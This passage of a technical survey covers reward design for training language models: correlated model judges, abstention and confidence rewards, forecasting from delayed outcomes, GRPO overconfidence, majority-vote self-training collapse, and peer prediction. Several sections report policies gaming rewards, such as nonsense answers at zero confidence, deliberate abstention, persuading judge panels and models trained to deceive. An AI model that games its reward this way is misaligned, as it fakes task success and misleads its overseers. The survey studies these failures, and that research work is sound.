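Averaging several judges would cancel their mistakes if the mistakes were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the number of judges $k$ and the average correlation between their errors $\bar{\phi}$ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

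$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.18$$

At a correlation of 0.391 between judges, an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving more weight to the better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

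*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat larger figure for ten open-weight models, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges even when all ten agreed. Two judges that differed only in their training seed made more similar errors than different models did on average, so shared training accounts for some of the overlap. Rentschler and Roberts also trained a policy against the averaged verdicts of four models, and it still learned to persuade most of them at once.

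Kohli's result should be read with some caution when applied to contested material. Where the 100 people were divided, a judge that sided with the minority was counted as wrong, though its reading may have been reasonable. Variation in how much people disagreed explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, but the problem would be much larger for the employment statement, where no majority label is worth treating as correct.

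Agreement among judges is still somewhat informative. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same label, they were right 91% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right about 63% of the time. A designer with a limited budget for labour economists could therefore send them the answers the judges disagree on, along with a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes that all the judges share.

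## Rewarding stated confidence and waiting for outcomes

A rubric can penalize an answer for sounding too sure, but the judge still has to decide how much confidence is too much. If the correct answer is known, or will be later, a formula can replace that judgment. The policy either declines to answer or attaches a probability to its answer, and the reward depends on whether the answer turns out to be right. This method can't score contested statements that will never have an outcome.

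### When "I don't know" pays

If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a wrong guess scores the same as no answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models that guess when uncertain to students facing hard exam questions.

The simplest correction gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the policy's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering earns $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average and abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore earns more on average only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

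To move that threshold to any level $t$, a designer can set the penalty for a wrong answer to $t/(1-t)$. Answering then pays when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. The penalty is 3 for a threshold of 75% and 9 for a threshold of 90%.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the +1, 0, −1 reward with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. A language model compared each answer with the answer key. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B when it could read retrieved documents.

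| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 for correct, −1 for anything else | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| +1, 0, −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +1, 0, −1 with a simple rule-based grader | 0% | 3.6% | 96.4% |

Compared with the two-level reward, the three-level reward lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. The middle score lets GRPO favor abstaining over answering wrongly. If a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-level reward gives both −1 and the policy learns nothing. The three-level reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer an advantage of −1.

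Changing the reward for abstaining also had the expected effect. A reward of −0.5 lowers the threshold to 25% confidence, and the model trained with it abstained on 15.4% of questions. A reward of +0.5 raises the threshold to 75%, and the model trained with it abstained on 33.7%. When abstaining earned 0, the rate was 24.0%.

For the last row of the table, Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model grader with a simple rule-based check, and the policy almost stopped answering. This is probably because such a check rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Suppose a grader accepts a share $s$ of correct answers and no wrong ones. The average reward for answering is then $2ps-1$, so answering is better than abstaining only when $p>1/(2s)$. If the grader accepts 80% of correct answers, the threshold rises from 50% to 62.5%. If it accepts fewer than half, even a policy that is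 always right does better by abstaining.

This reward can't distinguish "I don't know" from "nobody knows" as a response to the employment statement. A designer could enter "the evidence is divided" as the correct answer, but the policy might then learn to say that about anything that resembles a controversy.

### Scoring a stated probability

An abstention shows only that the policy's confidence was below some threshold. A stated probability gives more information, and a common way to grade it is the Brier score, $(q-a)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer with 70% confidence scores 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a speaker gets the best score on average by stating the probability they really believe.

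However, a policy that also chooses the answer can easily exploit the Brier score when that penalty is the whole reward. It can give a nonsense answer with a stated confidence of 0 and get a perfect score every time. When Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, its accuracy fell to zero.

Their own method, called RLCR, adds a reward for being correct:

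$$r=a-(q-a)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The policy earns the most by reporting $q=p$, because any other report incurs a penalty. An honest report earns $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the policy should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. Honest reports earn 0.36 and 0.09, respectively. If the policy gives the better answer but claims to be 90% sure, it earns $0.36 - (0.9 - 0.6)^2 = 0.27$.

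This result depends on the penalty having a limit. The log score, another proper scoring rule, gives $\ln q$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. The table compares the expected rewards for honest reports.

| Chance the answer is correct | Brier score alone | Correctness plus Brier score | Correctness plus log score |
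|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct earns less than deliberate nonsense. A larger bonus for correctness does not fully remove the problem. If the bonus is $\lambda$ and the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward changes with $p$ at a rate of $\lambda+\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is negative for any $\lambda$ when $p$ is close enough to zero. On very hard questions, the policy still gains by making its answer worse.

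Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a guessing game with five options. The model trained with the log score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier score guessed right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary factual questions, the log-score model did not collapse, and its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier-score model.

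### Does it make models better calibrated?

A model is calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it says 70%. To compute the calibration error, researchers group answers with similar stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed needed paragraphs from two thirds of them. Calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training on correctness and 0.03 after RLCR, while accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On mathematics, calibration error was 0.26 after ordinary training and 0.10 after RLCR.

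The calibration error of 0.03 doesn't show that the model could distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, because a model that said "62%" after every answer would have an error near zero. That model's Brier score would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The RLCR model scored 0.21, so it had learned to distinguish better answers from worse ones, but only moderately well. The method also worked less well on the newer Qwen3-8B, where the calibration error was still 0.23 after training.

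*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a later method, DCPO, that trains the words of the reasoning separately from the words that state confidence, because improving one can interfere with improving the other.

### Which confidence rewards can a policy exploit?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards for stated confidence are safe in theory. They consider any pair of functions that gives a reward $f(c)$ for a correct answer stated with confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. A safe pair must give the highest expected reward for reporting one's true confidence, and must never reward an answer more when it is less likely to be correct.

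They prove that every safe pair can be built from the abstention rule, apart from fixed amounts added to $f$ and $g$. Imagine many quizzes, each with its own threshold $t$ and penalty $t/(1-t)$. The policy states its confidence once, and the grader enters its answer in every quiz whose threshold is below that number. Adding up the results gives a safe reward, whatever non-negative weights the quizzes have. With a weight of $2(1-t)$, the total is

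$$f(c)=\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-c)^2 \qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c 2t\,dt=-c^2$$

which is exactly the RLCR reward.

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions similar to those used for RLCR, then measured its accuracy at different levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
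| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty is enough to make the reward unsafe. An honest report then earns $p(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is correct. This is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so the policy does better by giving up. As expected, the relative loss of accuracy was largest on hard questions. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy under both unsafe rewards fell to almost zero. On an easier set, the doubled Brier penalty made almost no difference, so one successful run doesn't show that a reward is safe.

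A safe reward doesn't guarantee good training either. One of the rewards that passed the theoretical test cut accuracy on the easier problems in the first mathematics set from 53% to 33%. The proofs also assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers.

### Turning forecasts into delayed rewards

To train on the forecast that US unemployment will average more than 5% next year, a designer fixes the source of the final figure and the date of the forecast. The policy reads material available on that date and states a probability $q$, and the system stores the whole attempt. When the figure comes out, the grader sets $y$ to 1 if the average is above 5% and 0 otherwise, then computes the reward $-(q-y)^2$. This reward needs no bonus for correctness, because the policy can't replace the statement with one that is sure to be false.

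Waiting a year for each reward would be very slow. Most researchers therefore use past events from after the model's training data ended, and hide everything published after the forecast date. Information can still leak through wrongly dated articles or the choice of questions. If a designer building the set in June keeps only resolved questions, a question such as "Will this happen by December?" can be included only because the event has already happened.

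Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took precautions against both problems. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated automatically. They used each question once, in chronological order, because repeated passes taught the model the outcomes. On 1,265 later questions, the combined forecast from seven attempts had a Brier score of 0.190. The original model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. The market's prices scored 0.151, so training closed less than half of the gap between the original model and the market.

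Rewarding forecasts by their outcomes also requires a way to decide what happened. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a separate language model that had access to later news but not to the forecasts. They discarded any event it couldn't resolve with high confidence. They trained the forecasting model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 events with the log score, and kept its probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 to limit the penalty for any single mistake. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. A model with seven times as many parameters but without this training had a Brier score of 0.211.

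*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on real future events instead of replaying past ones. Every evening, the models searched the web and forecast the answers to 500 questions due to be settled the next day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. The following evening, the system looked up the answers, filled in the rewards and updated the models. Over eight days, accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved.

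This live system has two weaknesses that matter for harder questions. On average, 35.65% of questions had no answer available at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. If questions about disputed or delayed events are more likely to be discarded, the policy learns mostly from straightforward ones. The models could also read prediction markets during their searches, so they may have partly learned to find the market price and repeat it.

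A question that takes a long time to settle can still provide more than one reward. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each event on several dates before it was settled, using a search limited to the news available on each date. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it is not comparable with the scores above. Training on several dates per event lowered it from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of later events and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. Training on one date per event lowered the first score only to 0.668. The advantage of several dates was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

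When Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06. Using articles found by the trained model instead of the untrained one improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, so most of the gain came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. For the unemployment forecast, a designer could score a new probability every month. But all twelve scores would depend on the same final figure, so they would be much weaker evidence of skill than scores on twelve separate events.

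### How GRPO can distort a forecast

A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the highest expected reward, but the standard version of GRPO can remove this incentive. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance that unemployment will average more than 5%, and a group contains two forecasts, an honest 0.3 and an overconfident 0.1. The table shows the advantage that the overconfident forecast receives.

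| How GRPO computes the advantage | If unemployment exceeds 5% (30% chance) | If it doesn't (70% chance) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group's mean | −0.16 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | −1 | +1 | +0.40 |

The forecast of 0.1 usually scores slightly better than the forecast of 0.3, but occasionally scores much worse. Subtracting the mean preserves that difference in size, so on average the policy moves towards 0.3. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, so the policy moves towards whichever forecast scores better more often, which here is the more extreme forecast of 0.1.

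*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) identified this cause after finding that models trained with GRPO to predict chance events became highly overconfident, while those trained with two other methods stayed well calibrated. In the Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% after standard GRPO training, compared with 7.9% when they left out the division. However, some answers from the model trained without the division mixed languages or turned into gibberish. Penalties for such text made it less common in a larger run.

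Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes, where the division can also flatten probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but left the share of correct top choices about the same, so a designer who monitors only accuracy would miss the damage. RLCR and Future-as-Label also leave out the division, and anyone training on stated probabilities with GRPO probably should too.

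### When no outcome is coming

No published figure will settle the employment statement, so it is tempting to let a panel's votes stand in for the outcome.

Suppose 60 out of 100 economists agree that a moderate rise reduces employment. For each training example, the designer draws one economist at random and sets $a$ to 1 if that person agrees. If the policy states a probability $q$ that the statement is true, its expected penalty is

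$$0.6(1-q)^2+0.4q^2=(q-0.6)^2+0.24$$

The expected penalty is lowest, at 0.24, when the policy reports 0.6. The policy has only learned to predict how economists vote, even though 0.6 looks like a well-calibrated answer to a hard question. If it had weighed the evidence correctly and concluded that the statement was 90% likely to be true, its penalty would rise to 0.33.

Other ways of using the votes are worse. If the designer records only the majority verdict, $a$ is always 1 and the policy does best by reporting 100% confidence. If the policy chooses its own answer under the RLCR reward, "it reduces employment" earns 0.6², or 0.36, and "it doesn't" earns 0.4², or 0.16. The policy therefore learns to give the majority's answer every time, with 60% confidence.

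The panel's votes can still serve as outcomes if the policy predicts how they split and presents the split as a survey result, not as the probability that the statement is true. Scoring answers by how well they match other answers needs no panel but carries a similar risk.

A designer can also look for related questions that will have a clear answer. One is whether restaurant employment in a particular state will be lower a year after a scheduled minimum-wage rise than it was before. Official figures would settle that, but not whether the rise caused the change. Another is whether the next major review of the research will report job losses on average, but this rewards a model for predicting what the literature will say. Both questions could teach a model something useful about labour markets, though neither provides the missing label for the disputed claim.

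In an argument about whether the minimum wage should rise, a stated probability makes sense only for factual claims, such as claims about how many workers would get a raise.

### Does the skill carry over?

A designer might still hope that a model trained on thousands of forecasts would give sensible probabilities for the employment statement, since both tasks involve weighing incomplete evidence and avoiding overconfidence.

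Some gains carry over to unfamiliar questions that have answers. The Future-as-Label model improved on Metaculus questions although it had never trained on any. The models in *FutureWorld* trained only on yes-or-no questions but also improved on multiple-choice and numerical ones. After training on CRAG, the model in *TruthRL* reduced its rate of wrong answers on grade-school mathematics from 16.3% to 12.7% without losing accuracy.

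The improvement in calibration is often much smaller on new material. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on the kind of question it trained on but averaged 0.21 across six other sets, which was still better than 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. This flaw is easy to check for on a contested statement, because a model that puts 70% on "reduces employment" and 60% on "does not reduce employment" is miscalibrated whatever the truth is. However, probabilities that add up to 100% can still be wrong.

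In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), standard methods for correcting a model's probabilities after training made calibration worse on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, but the paper's own method did not. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), nobody had yet tested whether a model trained on tens of thousands of questions written from news stories could match that performance in expert tournaments or in trading with real money.

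Calibration can also appear to carry over by coincidence. On one set of common-sense questions, the overconfident model from ordinary training looked well calibrated because its stated confidence was 85% to 100%, as usual, and the questions were easy enough for it to get about 90% of them right.

All of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, because nobody can measure calibration without them. Forecasting questions also differ from the employment statement in ways that could matter. They have clear criteria, they usually resolve within days or months, and the policy can learn how often similar events happen. No comparable record exists of how often disputed causal claims in economics turn out to be true.

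The closest available test would use disputes that new evidence settled after the model's training data ended. For example, a model that hadn't trained on any questions of this kind could estimate whether a contested published finding would hold up in a larger repeat study. Good calibration on this test would be much better evidence than another gain on Polymarket, though it would still cover only disputes that evidence could settle. Until someone runs such a test, designers should reward stated probabilities only on claims that will get an outcome. A model can still give a probability for the employment statement, but readers have no reason to treat it as calibrated.

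## Rewarding agreement when nobody has the answer

A designer with no answer key, no decisive document and no outcome to wait for can still use the model's own answers. Several methods reward an answer for agreeing with the model's other answers, its other beliefs, another model's answer, or signals inside the network. Most of these methods need few or no labels, so a designer could apply them to the employment statement right away. Whether they would help depends on why the answers agree.

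### Majority vote

In majority-vote training, the policy answers a prompt several times and the grader counts the final answers. Each answer that matches the most common one earns 1, and the rest earn 0.

Suppose 55% of the policy's answers say that a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces employment, and 45% say that it doesn't. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive a limit on how far one round of training can move such a split. If $p$ is the majority answer's probability and $\beta$ is the weight of a KL penalty that keeps the policy near its previous version, the limit is

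$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a probability of 55% rises to 77%, 90%, 96%, 98.5% and 99.5% over five rounds. Real training takes smaller steps but moves toward the same result. He et al. prove that the policy eventually gives only the initial majority answer, assuming that this answer keeps winning the vote and that every update makes it more likely.

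Training reinforces a false majority answer as fast as a true one. With few answers per vote, luck can also decide which side wins. An answer the model gives 45% of the time wins 43% of votes among three answers and 35% among fifteen. Whichever side wins, training removes the original split, which was a fair sign that the model had no firm view.

Certainty rewards skip the vote and pay the policy for being sure of its own words. He and colleagues compared four of them with majority vote and found that the five rewards failed in three different ways:

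| Reward | What earns it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common final answer | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities that are far from uniform | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Probability of the answer | A high product of all the words' probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next word | Repetitive text |
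| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the words written | Repetitive text |

The product of the word probabilities favours short answers because every extra word lowers it. Ten words with a probability of 0.9 each earn a reward of 0.35, while a hundred such words earn 0.00003. The averages favour repetition because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

For the main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three sets of competition problems, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training on the known answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Changing the batch size, the KL penalty, the sampling temperature or the number of answers per vote shifted when this happened but almost never prevented it. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000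 steps.

They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a certainty reward. The model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it started with, as the theory predicts.

Other results from the same study are harder to explain this way. After training on a single problem where the reward mostly favoured a wrong answer, the model correctly answered two unrelated problems it had previously got wrong. Training on 32 problems, chosen so that nearly all the majority votes were wrong, also improved scores on competition mathematics.

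### Why wrong votes can still teach

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at whole batches instead of single problems. All problems share the model's parameters, so each problem's answers change mostly because of the other problems in the batch. In batches of 64 to 128, a problem's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the update based on votes made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

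Rewarding agreement works if the wrong votes are wrong in unrelated ways. Wrong votes then push the model in random directions, so their total effect grows with the square root of their number. A hundred such pushes add up to about as much as ten in the same direction. The pushes from correct votes partly share a direction, so their total effect grows almost in proportion to the number of problems and outweighs that of the wrong votes in a large enough batch.

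Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the true labels in two ways. They flipped some at random, and flipped a similar share by a rule that favoured short answers over long ones. They then scored how closely the direction of the resulting update matched that of the update from the true labels, where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite.

| Share of labels flipped | At random | By a shared rule |
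|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Scores slightly above 1 are sampling error.) Majority vote scored 1.00 on the same answers, and about 1 on all five models they examined.

Majority vote and true labels pointed the same way at each step but produced different models. After 20 steps of training Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy on a standard mathematics test had risen by 23.7 points with majority vote and 26.2 points with true labels. But when the model answered each problem 64 times and the most common answer counted, accuracy had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority vote, and to 84.5% with true labels. Training with majority vote had mostly taught the model to give on its first try an answer it could already reach by voting.

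Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail on widely held misconceptions, where the wrong votes would all go to the same answer. They trained only one model, in short runs on mathematics, so this remains a prediction.

### Why more problems can cause a collapse

He et al. found that majority-vote training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more, although every run had 600 steps. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally.

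Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a more specific cause. In Ding's mathematical model, each yes-or-no problem has its own parameter, and all problems share another one, such as a general leaning towards "yes". With $N$ problems, each problem's own parameter receives $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives signal from every problem. A slight leaning towards "yes" tips some close votes to "yes", and training on those votes strengthens the leaning.

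With three answers per vote, the average push towards the leading answer is

$$F(p)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

A shared leaning grows while the leading answer's probability is below about 79% and fades once the answers are more settled. Adding problems slows down the settling, which gives the leaning more time to grow. The number of problems at which it takes over is roughly

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln(F^{*}/F(p_0))}$$

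where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random leaning, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter, $p_0$ is the leading answer's starting probability, and $F^{*}\approx0.096$ is the largest value of $F$.

In one set of simulations, problems started at about 62–38 and the threshold was 536. Accuracy stayed near its initial 80% below the threshold, but above it every problem ended up with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%. According to the formula, starting at 55–45 would lower the threshold to about 200, so a collection of disputed questions could be especially prone to collapse.

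Ding also trained a small neural network to compare sums of digits. The network never collapsed when its design removed the shared leaning, but it did when Ding restored enough of it. A bonus for balanced answers stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another irrelevant rule. Ding did not test pretrained language models, and the theory underestimated how often even the small network collapsed.

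The findings are compatible if the errors are mostly, but not entirely, unrelated. When a model trains on a single problem, voting strengthens whatever answer it already prefers. In a large batch, unrelated mistakes cancel and the model improves. But Wilson and colleagues measured a small common direction in the errors from one step to the next, with a score of 0.030 compared with 0.001 for a random reward. Over hundreds of steps, this shared error could plausibly grow into the collapse that He and colleagues saw, long after the 20-step runs had ended.

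The papers still conflict on what data to use. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied problems because errors could build up on repeated ones. But in experiments by He and colleagues, training was stable on 32 problems repeated 600 times and failed on the large sets. Ding's theory would explain this, since a few problems settle before a shared leaning can grow, but it still needs to be tested on a real language model.

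A better voting rule helps a little. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second vote after temporarily making the model less likely to repeat its first answers, then chooses the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares. An answer with 60% of the first vote and 10% of the second scores 0.17, while one with 30% and 40% scores 0.34. Across eight tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 50.9% with this rule, 50.2% with ordinary majority vote and 53.5% with true labels. Both votes still come from the same model, so a mistake repeated throughout its training data can win both.

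### Labels that fit together

Agreement can also be agreement between a model's verdicts on different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduce Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that predict one another and don't contradict one another. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

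$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples})-(\text{number of contradictions})$$

The probability $P$ comes from a pretrained model with no further training, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Under the contradiction rules, two different answers to the same sum can't both be right, and if answer A is better than B, then B isn't better than A. Without such rules, the search can get a high score by giving every example the same label.

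Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and improves them. It picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if the score falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck. It accepts fewer of these score-lowering changes as the search goes on.

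The model then trains on the labels it found. It judged solutions to mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after training on the correct labels. On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, its accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 92.0%. When judging which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and harmless, it reached 68.0% with ICM, compared with 65.5% after training on labels from people.

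Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A separate Anthropic reward model rated the assistant about as highly, on average, as one trained with production-quality human labels. The ICM-based assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

ICM can only bring out a concept that is already salient to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. They also say people would still have to check whether the model interprets a concept as intended. They couldn't rule out that the test questions were in the pretraining data for Llama, the model used for most of the results, though they point out that the data for the Claude assistant was new.

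The employment statement poses a different difficulty, because more than one set of beliefs about it is coherent. Suppose a designer gives ICM three claims, that total employment falls, that teenage employment falls and that employers cut hours, along with the three opposite claims. ICM can label the first three true and the others false, or the reverse, without contradiction. If the model can infer each label from the other five with a probability of 0.80 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, the sums of the logs are −1.34 and −1.73. ICM would choose the first set, and the labels would not show how close the second set's score was. The truth might be mixed, with teenagers losing jobs while total employment holds up. The correct labels could then score lower than either set, because they are harder to infer from one another.

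### Paying for a better prediction

Peer prediction rewards a person's answer according to how much it improves a prediction of someone else's answer. Suppose Ana and Ben each investigate whether a restaurant chain cut jobs. Before they report, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

They agree when both are right, which happens 64% of the time, or both wrong, which happens 4% of the time. Before hearing from Ana, a forecaster gives each of Ben's possible answers a probability of 50%. Afterwards, the forecaster gives 68% to the answer that matches Ana's. Ana's pay is the change in the log-probability of what Ben actually says, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms:

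$$\ln\frac{0.68}{0.50}=+0.307\ \text{if they match}\qquad \ln\frac{0.32}{0.50}=-0.446\ \text{if they don't}$$

| What Ana reports | Chance of matching Ben | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Her honest finding | 68% | +0.066 |
| Nothing informative | n/a | 0 |
| A coin toss presented as a finding | 50% | −0.069 |
| The opposite of her finding | 32% | −0.205 |

Ana earns the most here by reporting honestly, even though nobody ever learns whether the chain cut jobs. But this is true only because Ben is honest too. If both reverse their findings, their reports still match 68% of the time, and Ana earns the same +0.066.

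The idea comes from economics. Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" of 2004 addressed subjective questions, and Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser set out the peer-prediction method in 2005 to get informative feedback from people. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts a later mechanism by Schoenebeck and Yu to language models. Each model's answer serves in turn as the source and as the target. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target's text with and without seeing the source's answer. The source's reward is the difference in log-probability, averaged over all targets and experts. A proper scoring rule can also reward the expert for its estimates, though the experiments didn't use one.

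Their first theorem, which they take from the earlier economics, assumes that all the models and experts share the same prior beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains on average by changing only their own behaviour, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. "Honest" means reporting what one believes, so a model with a false belief is rewarded for stating it. The theorem allows other equilibria to give the same reward, as happens when Ana and Ben both reverse their findings.

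Their second theorem lets prior beliefs differ, provided that everyone's are independent draws from the same population and don't differ without limit. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium with probability $1-\delta$, where no one can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating, if the participants and the experts each number at least

$$16\,c\,\ln\!\left(c+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right)\qquad\text{where } c=\frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon}$$

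Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers, $I_0$ limits how informative one answer can be about another, and $L_0$ limits how much prior beliefs can differ. For a yes-or-no question with $I_0+L_0=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires about 630 participants and as many experts. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is still larger than the 0.066 Ana earns by answering honestly. Smaller pools may work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

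The experiments used much smaller pools. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of Llama, one told to deceive, answer questions from 85 fields, and trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. The training worked less well when a model judge with 135 million or 7 billion parameters chose the preferred answers.

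Peer prediction distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones better when the expert was much weaker than the models it assessed. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the source, and a misleading source harms its prediction more. They saw the same pattern with models from different families and with the reading model that Wen, Zhong and colleagues had trained by RLHF in their study of misleading answers.

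Results varied much more by subject. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that prior beliefs differ more outside science. If so, the method may work poorly on disputes among economists. The mix of participants also mattered. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive.

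### Reading the reward from inside the model

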